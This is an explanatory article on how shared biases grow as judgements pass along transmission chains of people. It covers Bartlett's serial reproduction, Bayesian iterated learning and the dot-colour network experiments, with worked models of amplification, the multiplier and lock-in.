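# Bias Amplification in Repeated Social Learning

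## What a chain of judgements is and what counts as amplification

Bias amplification in repeated social learning is the growth of a shared bias as judgements pass from one group of people to the next. Each group sees how the previous group answered a question, then gives its own answers, which the next group sees. If everyone starts out biased in the same direction, later groups may become more biased than their members would have been alone. This is awkward for a theory of rational belief because it can happen without anyone acting foolishly, since it is usually sensible to take account of what other people think.

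Suppose eight people each look at a hundred scattered blue and green dots for one second and say which colour there is more of. Six say blue. Eight new people read "6 of 8 chose blue", look at a display with the same mix of colours, and give their own answers. Seven of them say blue, so the next eight people read "7 of 8". *Bias amplification in experimental social networks is reduced by resampling* (Hardy, Thompson and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment of this kind that paid some participants for every dot of one colour, which gave them a reason to hope for that colour.

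Each group of eight is a wave. A transmission chain is a sequence of waves in which each wave's output is the next wave's input, and the seed is the input to the first wave. The solo baseline is the judgements of comparable people who see nobody else's answers. In the dot experiment, unlike in many chain experiments, the seed also came from solo judges, whose answers supplied the first tallies.

### Where the method came from

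Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist, published the first chain experiments in his 1932 book *Remembering*. He credited the idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had suggested doing something with the parlour game Russian Scandal. One person read a folk tale or a report of a sporting event and reproduced it from memory, the next person did the same with that version, and so on. Bartlett called this serial reproduction. His earlier methods had followed individuals one at a time. In *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), the reissued chapter that introduces serial reproduction, he explains that he wanted to study "the combination of changes brought about by many different individuals". The texts shrank and lost their details, as Mesoudi and Whiten (2008) recount in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*. They also gradually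 changed to fit what the readers already knew, as English participants dropped supernatural episodes that made no sense to them or replaced them with familiar events.

Psychologists ran more such chains for two decades and then largely lost interest. Interest revived around 2000, when there was a body of theory to test. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, trace this theory to Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, who about fifty years ago adapted the mathematics of population genetics to the spread of ideas and habits. Linguists had their own model, iterated learning, in which each learner infers a language from the previous learner's utterances and produces utterances for the next. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up when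 the learners reason by Bayes' rule.

### How one person weighs a tally

Bayes' rule is the standard recipe for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It starts from a prior, the probabilities a person gives to the possible answers before seeing the evidence. With only two answers the recipe is short: take the prior odds on blue and multiply them by how much more likely the evidence would be if blue were right than if green were. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. On the log-odds scale zero means evens, positive numbers favour blue, negative numbers favour green, and independent pieces of evidence simply add up. For a person who has seen *k* of *n* earlier judges choose blue, Hardy and colleagues write the sum as

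log-odds of blue = α(*k* − *n*/2) + γ + β

Here β is the shared bias that everyone in the chain brings to the task, and γ is the private evidence the person gets from looking at the dots. The social weight α is how far each additional observed vote for blue moves the person towards blue.

Take β = 0.2, a mild lean that by itself would put blue at 55 per cent. The display looks slightly green to this person, so γ = −0.3. Alone, the total is −0.1 and blue stands at 47.5 per cent. Now add a tally of 6 out of 8 with α = 0.25. The tally contributes 0.25 × (6 − 4) = 0.5, the total rises to 0.4, and blue stands at 60 per cent. Someone who by a whisker would have favoured green now favours blue. (The model also assumes that people say blue as often as they think it probable, so 60 per cent is the chance of a blue vote as well as the strength of the belief.)

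To derive the social term, Hardy and colleagues assume that each earlier judge was right with the same probability, independently of the others. Every blue vote then multiplies the odds by a fixed factor and every green vote divides them by it, so only the difference between the number of blue and green votes matters. An α of 0.25 corresponds to assuming that each earlier judge was right only about 53 times in 100. The term does not allow for the earlier judges having had a β of their own.

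### Where a chain settles

A Markov chain is a sequence in which the chances for the next state depend on the present state and on nothing earlier. A series of waves fits the description if each wave sees only the tally just before it. Griffiths and Kalish illustrate the mathematics with two languages; two colours will do as well. Put one person at each link. Someone whose predecessor said blue says blue with probability 0.8, and someone whose predecessor said green says blue with probability 0.4. Run the chain once from a green seed and once from a blue one:

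| Person in the chain | Chance of "blue" after a green seed | Chance of "blue" after a blue seed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Both columns approach two-thirds. At that point, the chain is at blue two-thirds of the time and leaves with probability 0.2, and at green one-third of the time and leaves with probability 0.4, so it switches equally often in each direction. This long-run pattern, which further links no longer change, is the stationary distribution. For two states, the long-run share of blue is the chance of switching to blue divided by the sum of the two switching chances, here 0.4/(0.2 + 0.4). Each chain keeps switching between the colours, and two-thirds is the share of links at blue in a long chain, or the share of chains at blue if many run side by side.

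The switching chances also determine how fast the chain settles. The distance from the stationary value is multiplied at each link by one minus the sum of the two switching chances, which is 0.4 in the example. If people switched far less often, with chances of 0.02 and 0.04, the long-run share would still be two-thirds, but the factor would be 0.94 and the chain would need about 74 links to get as close as the example does in five. Laboratory chains seldom run beyond ten or so links, so a slow one can end long before it has settled. If nobody ever departed from their predecessor, each colour would be what Griffiths and Kalish call a sink, a state the chain never leaves once it enters, so the seed would determine the outcome.

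### Three things "amplification" can mean

In the table, the bias towards blue rises at every link after a green seed and falls at every link after a blue seed, even though the people are exactly the same. So if "amplification" means that the bias exceeds what was in the seed, whether a chain shows amplification depends on which seed the experimenter chose.

Amplification can also mean that the bias exceeds what people show alone. By this definition, whether the chain amplifies does not depend on the seed once it has settled. Suppose the displays carry no useful information, and the odds on blue are 4 to 1 after a blue predecessor and 2 to 3 after a green one. The midpoint of these odds on the log-odds scale is 0.49, which is β, the lean towards blue when there is no predecessor. People with this lean would say blue 62 per cent of the time alone, while the chain settles at 67 per cent. The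 chain therefore amplifies the bias modestly, even in the run where the share of blue fell throughout.

The remaining meaning is that the chain moves the group further from the truth. That is usually what people fear when they hear the word, and it doesn't follow from either of the others. Imagine a task in which blue is the majority in exactly half the displays. People judging alone say blue 60 per cent of the time and are right 60 per cent of the time. Three invented chains of such people might end like this:

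| Chain | Blue answers in the seed | Blue answers in the last wave | Correct answers in the last wave | More biased than the seed? | More biased than solo judges? | Less accurate than solo judges? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 56% | 62% | yes | no | no |
| B | 80% | 68% | 57% | no | yes | yes |
| C | 60% | 66% | 66% | yes | yes | no |

Splitting the displays by their true colour shows how bias and accuracy can both rise in chain C. Suppose the solo judges answer blue on 70 per cent of the displays where blue really is the majority and on 50 per cent of the others, and that in the last wave these figures are 82 and 50 per cent. The additional blue answers all fall on displays where blue is correct, so they raise accuracy as well as bias. This can also happen outside this invented example, because γ and β enter the formula above in the same way, so a tally passes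 on both what earlier people saw and what they were inclined to say. Hardy and colleagues predicted and observed a rise in accuracy alongside the rise in bias.

Even the comparison with solo judges depends on the standard used. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, wrote about juries and committees, which reach one decision together, but their method also applies to chains. They define bias as a systematic departure from a standard of judgement, measure it for groups and for individuals, and subtract the individuals' bias from the groups', so a positive difference means that the groups are more biased. The standard may be a theoretical ideal, such as blue on half the trials, or a rule that some piece of information should make no difference. Under such a rule, bias is the difference between the judgements of people who have the information and those of people who don't,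 or who have a different version of it.

The two measures can give opposite results. Suppose individuals answer blue 60 per cent of the time when paid for blue dots and 44 per cent when paid for green, while groups answer blue 65 and 55 per cent of the time. When paid for blue, groups are 15 points from the ideal of 50 and individuals are 10 points from it, so groups are more biased by that measure. But changing the payment shifts the groups' answers by 10 points and the individuals' by 16, so groups are less biased by the other measure. Kerr and colleagues surveyed the experiments comparing groups with individuals and found no general pattern in which of the two is more biased.

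### Solo controls and the shape of the chain

An experimenter who finds 66 per cent blue answers in the eighth wave needs a solo group to tell whether the tally amplified the bias. The participants leaned towards blue before they saw any tally, so 66 per cent may be what they would have answered alone. Comparing the eighth wave with the first doesn't settle the question either, for the reason shown in the table of seeds. Hardy and colleagues therefore kept recruiting solo judges alongside the social waves, assigned people to the conditions at random, and showed both groups the same displays, which leaves the tally as the main thing that could explain a difference.

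It is harder to say which solo judge a chain should be compared with, because the result can depend on how much time the solo judge gets. Derex and colleagues had 570 students play a computer game in which players earn points by combining raw materials into tools and eventually into totem poles. Some students worked in chains of four, each playing for 25 minutes and inheriting the recipes that the previous player had discovered. Others worked alone over four separate 25-minute sessions, keeping their own recipes from one session to the next. The chains improved with each generation, so they did better than a lone player with 25 minutes, but they finished an average of 285 points behind the lone players who had the full 100 minutes.

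The researchers don't conclude that equal time is the fair test. The returning players had four times the practice of anyone in a chain, and by their last session they needed about 3 minutes to rebuild what they had inherited, while chain members needed nearly 9. The one-off solo judgement seems a better comparison for studying bias, since a member of a wave also does the task only once.

Having one person repeat the task alone also helps separate the effect of passing material between people from the effect of repetition. *Bartlett revisited* (2014) compares one person repeatedly recalling a word list with a chain of people passing the list along. The lists came from a standard procedure for provoking false memories, in which people tend to "recall" a related word that was never on the list. Recall of the real words held steady in individuals but fell markedly along the chains, while recall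 of the false words stayed level in both. False words therefore made up a larger share of what the chains remembered, although people produced no more of them than before. Anyone who measures a bias as a proportion should check whether biased responses increased or other responses decreased.

The shape of the chain also limits what an experiment can show. A linear chain, with one person per link, shows most clearly how a single person changes the material they receive. Critics object that people outside the laboratory learn from several others, and repeatedly. Derex and colleagues agree, but defend the simple design because it lets an experimenter vary one thing at a time. Derex and Brand point out in *Studying long-term evolutionary processes over short time scales* that a linear chain also depends on one individual per generation, so somebody who ignores, forgets or misreads the message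 disrupts transmission to everyone after them. Experimenters guard against this by running several chains in parallel. Because each person's answer depends on the one before, only whole chains count as independent observations, and twenty people in one chain are much weaker evidence than twenty people split among five.

Layered groups, like the waves of eight, spread that risk. They also produce a tally with a margin, which a linear chain with single answers cannot, so a researcher can test whether 7 of 8 moves people more than 5 of 8 does, which is what α measures. However, each link requires eight recruits, and a wave cannot start until the last one has finished. Mesoudi and Whiten describe two other group designs, one in which newcomers gradually replace the members and one in which the same people stay together throughout. In both, people can influence each other back and forth, which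 makes it harder to tell whose leaning came from whom. In the wave design, influence runs one way only, and nobody sees their own earlier vote in the tally, at least not directly.

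## How a small bias compounds when each wave sees the last one's votes

In the dot experiment, one wave could influence the next only through a tally of its votes, such as "6 of 8 chose green". To find out whether these tallies could pass on a bias, Hardy, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, recruited 2,400 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person judged eight displays.

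### How the experiment worked

Every display had 100 dots, of which 48, 49, 51 or 52 were a given colour, so the margin was never more than four dots. Each colour was in the majority half the time. A correct answer earned 50 points, worth five cents. In two of the four conditions, people also earned one point for every dot of one colour. This bonus came to about 50 points per display whatever they answered. Somebody paid for green dots therefore gained nothing by calling a blue display green, and risked losing five cents. If the bonus changed people's answers, it presumably did so by changing what they saw, which psychologists call motivated perception.

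The four conditions were the combinations of bonus or no bonus with tally or no tally. Each condition had ten networks, with eight people in each wave. Everyone in wave 1 judged alone, so wave 2 was the first to see a tally. Every tally came from the viewer's own network. People read the tally before the display appeared and could see it again while they chose an answer.

Each wave contained four people paid for blue dots and four paid for green, so their biases should have cancelled out. To prevent this, Hardy and colleagues recorded each vote as for or against the voter's own paid colour, then translated it for the next viewer. If six of eight had chosen the colour they were paid for, the next person paid for blue read that six of eight chose blue, while the next person paid for green read that six of eight chose green. They also swapped the dots' colours in the same way, so the tally was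 accurate for an equivalent display with the colours exchanged.

This recoding makes each network behave as if everyone in it shared a bias. It also prevents a general preference for one colour from being mistaken for an effect of the bonus. But it makes the design somewhat artificial, since nobody in Experiment 1 saw the actual votes of a like-minded group. In a second experiment, the recoding was dropped and everyone in a network had the same paid colour. The networks were again more biased than solo judges, at 56.7 per cent compared with 54.0 per cent.

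### What the networks did

People without a colour bonus were also assigned a colour in the records, though they did not know it. The table shows how often people chose their paid or assigned colour.

| Condition | Chose the paid or assigned colour | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, no colour bonus | 52.6% | 60.4% |
| Alone, colour bonus | 56.2% | 60.8% |
| Network, no colour bonus | 51.2% | 65.4% |
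| Network, colour bonus | 61.8% | 64.6% |

Among people paid a bonus for one colour, those in networks chose that colour 5.6 percentage points more often than those alone, and were right 3.8 points more often. Both differences are well beyond what chance would produce. The lean towards the paid colour almost doubled, from 6.2 points above an unbiased 50 per cent to 11.8.

The ratio is bigger by the other standard that Kerr and colleagues describe, which compares people with and without the bonus. The bonus moved solo answers by 3.6 points and network answers by 10.6, nearly three times as much. The two ratios differ mainly because solo judges with no bonus chose their assigned colour more than half the time, although they had no way of knowing which it was. Dot sizes were random, and the corresponding waves in all four conditions saw the same displays, so perhaps the dots of the assigned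 colour happened to be a little larger. The networks were more biased by either measure, but "almost doubled" is only a rough figure.

Sharing votes helped people with a bonus only when the paid colour really was in the majority. Hardy and colleagues analysed those displays separately from the rest. On those displays, accuracy was 67.0 per cent alone and 76.4 per cent in networks. On the others, it was 54.6 per cent alone and 52.8 per cent in networks, a difference small enough to be chance. People in networks with no bonus did better than solo judges on both kinds of display.

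People evidently responded to the margin of the previous wave's vote, rather than just to seeing green icons before they looked for green dots. Ties allow a test of this. When the previous wave had split four to four, the software picked a colour at random and announced that four of eight had chosen it. If seeing the icons were enough to sway people, the announced colour should have influenced their judgements. It had no detectable effect on the 792 judgements that followed a tie, whereas the paid colour had a strong one.

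### From votes to a choice

The social weight α follows from the assumption that the earlier judges were independent of each other and equally reliable. Suppose that each picked the true colour with probability 1 − ε, and that *k* of *n* chose green. If green is the true colour, then *k* people were right and *n* − *k* were wrong, and the probability of those votes is

(1 − ε)^*k* · ε^(*n* − *k*)

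If blue is the true colour, the same votes have probability

ε^*k* · (1 − ε)^(*n* − *k*)

Dividing the first expression by the second shows how strongly the votes favour green:

((1 − ε)/ε)^(2*k* − *n*)

The logarithm of this is (2*k* − *n*) · ln((1 − ε)/ε). Setting α = 2 ln((1 − ε)/ε) turns it into α(*k* − *n*/2). The factor of two is there because *n* is fixed, so one more vote for green also means one fewer for blue.

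Adding γ and β, here a lean towards green, completes the choice rule:

log-odds of green = α(*k* − *n*/2) + γ + β

Log-odds of *x* correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). The graph of this function is the S-shaped logistic curve. It is steepest at *x* = 0, where adding 0.1 to the log-odds raises the probability by 2.5 percentage points, and it flattens as the probability approaches 0 or 100 per cent.

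Hardy and colleagues fitted the formula to the answers of people in networks with a bonus and estimated α at 0.232, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.199 to 0.265. That estimate implies that ln((1 − ε)/ε) is 0.116 and 1 − ε is 0.529. People therefore acted as if each vote had a 53 per cent chance of being right, although solo judges were right about 60 per cent of the time. A unanimous vote for green would move an otherwise undecided person only to 72 per cent.

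That figure describes behaviour and may not reflect what people believed about the other voters. A wish to go along with the group would also produce a positive α. Brock and Durlauf (2001) start from that wish in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions* and also arrive at a logistic choice rule. The payment for correct answers gave people a reason to treat the votes as information, but the fit can't separate that motive from a wish to conform.

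The formula also keeps β fixed whatever people learn from each other. That is reasonable when they see only a number, but conversation could change β. In an online experiment, Grunewald, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) found that communication between people with identical biases weakened their motivated beliefs. The beliefs persisted when people communicated while exposed to a range of outside opinions. So a shared bias does not always grow when like-minded people influence each other.

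### The bias from wave to wave

Everyone in a wave who sees the same tally has the same chance *p* of choosing green, if their biases are equal. The number of green votes in the new wave is then like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. Statisticians call this a binomial distribution. In symbols, with *k*ₜ for the green votes in wave *t*,

*k*ₜ ~ Binomial(*n*, 1/(1 + e^(−α(*k*ₜ₋₁ − *n*/2) − γ − β)))

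Only the latest tally matters, so this is a Markov chain with *n* + 1 possible states, from no green votes to all green.

The human percentages above are averages over all the waves in a condition, so they don't show how the bias grew. The formula can supply a picture of it. Take a display that favours neither colour, so γ = 0, and let *n* = 8 and α = 0.232. For β use 0.268, which Hardy and colleagues estimated from the solo judges with a bonus. Put the average number of votes from each wave into the formula for the next:

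| Wave | Average votes seen for the paid colour, out of 8 | Log-odds of choosing it | Share choosing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | none shown | 0.268 | 56.7% |
| 2 | 4.53 | 0.392 | 59.7% |
| 3 | 4.77 | 0.447 | 61.0% |
| 4 | 4.88 | 0.472 | 61.6% |
| 5 | 4.93 | 0.483 | 61.8% |
| 8 | 4.96 | 0.491 | 62.0% |

People in each wave are no more biased than those in the first (β = 0.268 throughout), but they add their bias to a tally that already contains it, so taking the votes at face value is a mistake. The bias in the votes grows by less each time because each wave passes on only part of any additional bias it receives.

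Working with averages ignores the fact that groups of eight vary by chance. An exact calculation is possible because the chain has a convenient symmetry: in the long run, a wave with *k* votes followed by one with *j* votes is exactly as common as the reverse. It follows that the long-run probability of *k* votes is proportional to

C(*n*, *k*) · e^((γ + β − α*n*/2)*k*) · (1 + e^(α(*k* − *n*/2) + γ + β))^*n*

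where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. For the values in the table this gives a long-run share of 61.5 per cent, so the averages were a good guide. It also shows that lopsided votes become more common. Seven or eight of the eight choose the paid colour in about 15 per cent of waves, compared with under 8 per cent for groups of solo judges.

### Why accuracy rises with the bias

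Since γ and β enter the formula only as a sum, the chain amplifies both in the same way. If β were zero and γ were 0.268, the shares in the table would be the same but would count as growing accuracy.

γ changes sign from one display to another, while β is always positive, so the two reinforce each other when the paid colour is in the majority and conflict when it is in the minority. In Hardy and colleagues' estimates from solo judges, averaged over people paid for blue and for green, γ is about 0.58 for a display with 52 dots of the paid colour and 0.32 for one with 51. For displays with 48 and 49 dots, it is about −0.58 and −0.32. The sum of γ and β is therefore 0.84 or 0.58 when the paid colour is in the majority, and −0.31 or −0.05 when it is in the minority. A chain has much more to amplify in the first case, which partly explains the lopsided gain in accuracy.

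It does not explain all of it, though. The solo estimates imply that accuracy should also have risen a little on the unfavourable displays, and it didn't. Hardy and colleagues also fitted β separately for people in the networks, and got 0.371 instead of 0.268. The last two columns of the table below show the results of putting these values into the formula for the displays people actually saw, starting from the solo votes of wave 1 and averaged over waves 2 to 8.

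| | Alone, observed | Networks, observed | Networks, formula with β = 0.268 | Networks, formula with β = 0.371 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct when the paid colour was the majority | 67.0% | 76.4% | 76% | 79% |
| Correct when it was the minority | 54.6% | 52.8% | 58% | 53% |
| Correct overall | 60.8% | 64.6% | 67% | 66% |
| Chose the paid colour | 56.2% | 61.8% | 59% | 63% |

The 62 per cent calculated for a neutral display is close to the 61.8 per cent observed partly by luck, because the solo bias yields only 59 per cent with the real displays. The higher β comes closer on three of the four rows, but it would overshoot on a neutral display, where the chain would settle at 66 per cent.

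If the formula were complete, the two values of β would be expected to agree, because people were randomly assigned to see a tally or not. Their 90 per cent intervals, 0.218 to 0.320 and 0.302 to 0.440, barely overlap. Tied votes provide another check on β, because they contribute nothing to the formula. On tied displays, being paid for green instead of blue shifted the log-odds of green by 0.76. This shift is twice β, so β is 0.38, close to the higher estimate.

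One possible explanation is that people gave slightly more weight to votes for their paid colour. Suppose they treated a vote for that colour as right 53.2 per cent of the time and a vote against it as right 52.6 per cent of the time. Four votes of each kind would then produce a lean of about 0.1 towards the paid colour, which is the size of the gap. The data neither confirm nor rule this out. Estimated bias also varied much more among people in the networks than among solo judges. The fit gives everyone the same α, so some of that variation may instead reflect differences in how much people trusted the tally.

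With the higher β of 0.371, the formula already puts wave 2 at 61 per cent, so a single exposure to solo votes would account for most of the difference between networks and solo judges. The observed average of 61.8 per cent fits both a bias that built up over several waves and one that mostly jumped at the start. The better evidence for compounding is α, which shows that people moved towards whatever the tally favoured, so a wave that saw a more biased tally would have given more biased answers.

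### The multiplier

For small biases there is a simple formula for the total growth. Near 50 per cent, the logistic curve is almost a straight line with a slope of one quarter. Write *d* for the amount by which the share choosing green exceeds one half, and *b* for γ + β. The previous wave's average tally exceeds *n*/2 by *nd*, so

*d* in the next wave ≈ (α*n*/4) · *d* + *b*/4

The term *b*/4 is the lean that people would show alone. The factor α*n*/4, or *r* for short, is the fraction of the previous wave's lean that gets through to the next. After many waves the total is

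(*b*/4) · (1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …) = (*b*/4) · 1/(1 − *r*)

The 1 is a person's own lean, *r* is what reaches them from the wave before, *r*² comes from two waves back, and so on. With α = 0.232 and *n* = 8, *r* is 0.464 and the multiplier 1/(1 − α*n*/4) is about 1.9. Given the uncertainty about α, the multiplier could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 2.1. With β = 0.268, the solo lean is 6.7 points, and a multiplier of 1.9 raises it to 12.5. This is slightly more than the table gives because the real curve is not a straight line.

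The same *r* determines how quickly the bias grows to its final level. By the fourth wave, only *r*⁴, or about 5 per cent, of the eventual growth remains. The effect of an unusual seed is also multiplied by *r* at each wave.

*Population-level amplification of perceptual bias* (Hardy, Thompson and colleagues, 2020), the first report of the experiment, emphasised that social interaction can amplify even weak biases. But the multiplier doesn't depend on the size of the bias, so with the fitted α a lean of one point grows to only about two. For a weak bias to become a strong one, *r* has to be close to 1, and a modest increase in trust would be enough for that. If people had credited each vote with 55.6 per cent reliability instead of 52.9, α would have been 0.45 and the multiplier 10. In that case, a bias of 0.268 is too big for the straight-line approximation, but the full formula still has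 it settling at 78 per cent instead of 62.

### When the group locks in

As α*n* approaches 4, the multiplier goes to infinity, so the approximation no longer holds. A graph with this wave's share of green on the horizontal axis and the next wave's average share on the vertical axis shows what happens instead. The formula gives an S-shaped curve. Wherever the curve crosses the diagonal, the next wave's average share equals this wave's share.

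With *b* = 0, the curve always crosses the diagonal at 50 per cent, with a slope of α*n*/4. If the slope is below 1, the curve is flatter than the diagonal and they meet only there, so any chance majority shrinks from one wave to the next. If the slope is above 1, a small majority for either colour grows until the curve bends back to the diagonal. There are then three crossings. The middle one is unstable, and the outer two are self-sustaining majorities, one for each colour.

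The model that Brock and Durlauf built for people who want to conform has the same threshold. Blume and Durlauf, in *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models*, point out that physicists use its equation to describe how a magnet acquires a direction. Each atom tends to line up with the average of the others, as each person leans towards the majority. The theorem they quote also covers people with a private preference, for whom the threshold is higher. With β = 0.268 and a neutral display, α*n* must exceed about 5.5 before a majority against the shared bias can sustain itself.

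How far a group of eight is from lock-in therefore depends on how reliable people take each vote to be. For a neutral display and β = 0.268, the outcomes are:

| Reliability credited to each vote | α | α*n* | Where the average share for the paid colour settles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52.9% (fitted) | 0.232 | 1.9 | 62% |
| 55.6% | 0.45 | 3.6 | 78% |
| 56.2% | 0.50 | 4.0 | 83% |
| 60% | 0.81 | 6.5 | 96% or 8%, depending on the start |

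The last row shows what would happen if people fully trusted the votes. Solo judges were right about 60 per cent of the time, so a person who treated the votes as independent evidence of that quality would use an α of about 0.81. In a group of such people, a share above 39 per cent for the paid colour tends to rise to 96 per cent, and a lower share tends to fall to 8 per cent. About 23 per cent of solo groups of eight would produce three or fewer votes for the paid colour, which is below the dividing line. Many chains that started this way would end up, at least for a while, with nearly everyone choosing the unpaid colour.

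The dots can still prevent this if they are clear enough. With α at 0.81, an opposing majority of votes can't last once γ and β add up to more than about 0.56. When most of the dots were the paid colour, the sum was 0.58 or 0.84, so only a correct majority would last. When most were the other colour, the evidence and the bias conflicted and the two terms nearly cancelled, so either majority could have lasted, including the wrong one.

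### Why small groups still switch

The two majorities are permanent only in an infinitely large group, which is what the graph describes because it follows the average. In a group of eight, every vote is partly a matter of chance. If the last tally was 1 of 8 for green, four or five of the next eight could still choose green, though this is unlikely, and after that the pull towards blue is gone. Because any tally can follow any other, the chain eventually visits all of them and has a single stationary distribution, wherever it starts. Above the threshold, this distribution has two peaks instead of one.

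Blume and Durlauf describe the same contrast in a version where people revise their choices one at a time at random moments, instead of in waves. Over any fixed period, a large enough population stays close to its average path, so it remains near whichever majority it reached first. In the long run, a finite population moves between the two majorities. As people's choices become less random, it spends almost all its time at the majority that fits their private preference.

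In groups of eight with α = 0.81, β = 0.268 and a neutral display, it takes about 50 waves on average for a majority to favour the paid colour after a unanimous vote against it. A majority for the paid colour lasts roughly 2,000 waves before the group switches firmly to the other side. In the long run, 97 per cent of waves have a majority for the paid colour. Switches in either direction would almost never occur in an experiment with eight waves, so a consensus that would eventually dissolve would look permanent. The waits lengthen very quickly in larger groups, because more people have to break away at once.

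### The price of trusting the votes too little

The participants discounted the votes so heavily that they stayed well short of lock-in, but they also gave up some accuracy. If eight solo judges are each right 60 per cent of the time, independently, their majority is right about 71 per cent of the time, with a coin toss for ties. Somebody in wave 2 could have beaten the networks' average of about 65 per cent by copying that majority without looking at the dots. This works only once, because if all of wave 2 copied the majority, wave 3 would see eight votes for the same colour and no new information from the dots.

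It is unclear how cautious participants would be in larger groups. In Hardy and colleagues' formula, each vote has a fixed weight, so the tally's total influence grows with the number of voters. At the fitted α of 0.232, α*n* passes the threshold of 4 once there are 18 votes. Blume and Durlauf divide the social influence by the number of other people, so it depends on the percentage who chose green, not the count. In that case, a larger group would be no closer to the threshold. We can't tell from Experiment 1 which formula is right, because everyone who saw a tally saw eight votes.

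## When a chain returns to the learners' own bias and when it exaggerates it

People in the dot networks ended up more biased than people who judged alone, but not every chain amplifies bias. Griffiths and Kalish proved that a chain of learners settles at exactly the bias each learner started with, whatever the seed, under certain conditions. The learners must share a prior, know how the person before them turns a belief into the output they see, and answer by sampling, which means choosing each option with the probability they assign to it. The formula for the dot experiment also assumes sampling, so sampling alone does not prevent amplification.

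### A chain that returns to the prior

In a hypothetical village with two dialects, speakers of dialect A form 70 per cent of their plurals with -s and the rest with -n, while speakers of dialect B do the reverse. A child hears a few plurals from one adult, decides which dialect the adult speaks, and speaks it from then on. The next child learns from the first, and so on. Before hearing any plurals, every child gives dialect A the same prior probability, π.

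Write P(*d*|A) for the probability that a speaker of A produces a particular set of plurals *d*, and P(*d*|B) for the same probability with a speaker of B. Before listening, the child expects *d* with probability

P(*d*) = πP(*d*|A) + (1 − π)P(*d*|B)

By Bayes' rule, a child who hears *d* gives dialect A the probability πP(*d*|A)/P(*d*), and a sampler adopts A with exactly that probability. To get the chance that a child of a B speaker switches to A, weight this by how often a B speaker produces *d*, and add up over every possible *d*:

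chance of switching from B to A = Σ P(*d*|B) · πP(*d*|A)/P(*d*) = πM

Here M stands for Σ P(*d*|A)P(*d*|B)/P(*d*), which is the same in both directions. The chance of switching from A to B is therefore (1 − π)M. The rule for two-state chains then gives the long-run share of A:

πM / (πM + (1 − π)M) = π

M cancels, so the result does not depend on how many plurals the children hear or how clearly those plurals distinguish the dialects. This holds only if M is not zero. M would be zero if no set of plurals could come from both dialects, and every later generation would then keep the first adult's dialect. Griffiths and Kalish prove the same result for any finite number of hypotheses.

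The prior doesn't build up, even though each child applies it to plurals that earlier children's priors have already influenced. Once 60 per cent of the adults across many such chains speak A, a prior of 60 per cent is an accurate estimate of what the next adult speaks. Some children hear more -s and become surer of A, others hear more -n and become less sure, and these changes average out to zero. Statisticians use the same alternation between hypotheses and data, called Gibbs sampling, to draw from distributions that are too complicated to work with directly.

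M matters for speed. The two switching chances add up to M, so each link multiplies the seed's influence by 1 − M. With a prior of 60 per cent, the dialect example gives:

| Plurals each child hears | M | Share of the seed's influence left after one link | Links until less than 5% is left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.73 | 27% | 3 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 44% | 4 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 73% | 10 |

When learners have better evidence about the previous speaker, they copy more faithfully, so the chain's starting point influences it for longer. Griffiths and Kalish found the same effect when they reduced the rate of speech errors.

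If the first adult speaks B, the share of children who choose A rises at every link until it reaches 60 per cent. The chain has amplified the bias compared with the first adult's speech, but only up to the learners' own level, since a child who had heard no plurals would also choose A 60 per cent of the time.

The proof fails if learners have different priors, get fresh evidence from the world, or are wrong about where their data come from. People in the dot networks apparently made this last mistake when they took votes at face value.

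### A test with human learners

An experiment with 288 psychology students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested the prediction. Each student saw a horizontal blue bar and used a slider to set the height of a red one. In 50 training trials, a yellow bar then showed the correct height, so the student could learn how height depended on width. Another 50 trials followed without correction, half of them with new widths. The answers from this second set became the next student's training material. The students did not know they were part of a chain.

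There were 32 chains of nine students. Eight chains started from a rule that wider blue bars went with taller red ones, eight from the opposite rule, eight from a U-shaped curve, and eight from random pairings. Earlier research had indicated that people expect wider to mean taller, since they tend to answer that way at first and need the least training to learn that rule.

In 28 of the 32 chains, students ended with the rule that wider means taller, usually within a few generations. Three chains ended with the opposite rule and one had not settled. All eight chains that started from the opposite rule kept it for at least one generation, and it also appeared in three chains that started from the U-shaped curve or random pairings. We would expect this if the students' prior put most of its weight on "wider means taller" and a little on "wider means shorter".

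The seeds clearly lost most of their influence, but it is less clear that the chains settled at the prior. Nobody had measured the students' prior probability for each rule, and 32 chains are too few to estimate the long-run shares precisely. If students' real preference for the wider-means-taller rule was weaker than the chains' final shares suggest, the same result would be evidence of exaggeration.

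Existing languages provide some outside evidence. In languages with only three colour terms, one usually covers light colours, another dark colours and the third reddish colours. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* reports that passing colour terms from person to person moves them towards such patterns. But a resemblance to real languages cannot show that a chain matches the learners' prior, because real languages have also passed through long chains of learners, which could have exaggerated the same bias.

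### Learners who choose the likeliest answer

Instead of sampling, learners may maximise, which means always choosing the answer they think most probable. This gives a child in the village the best chance of choosing the adult's actual dialect, but it also changes where the chain ends up.

Suppose the prior is 60/40 in favour of A and each child hears two plurals. A child who hears two -s endings chooses A. One of each favours neither dialect, so the child follows the prior and again chooses A. Two -n endings favour B by (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which outweighs the prior odds of 1.5 to 1, so the child chooses B.

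An A speaker produces two -n endings with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which is the chance of switching from A to B. A B speaker's child stays with B only after hearing two -n endings, which happens with probability 0.49, so the chance of switching to A is 0.51. The long-run share of A is 0.51/(0.51 + 0.09), or 85 per cent.

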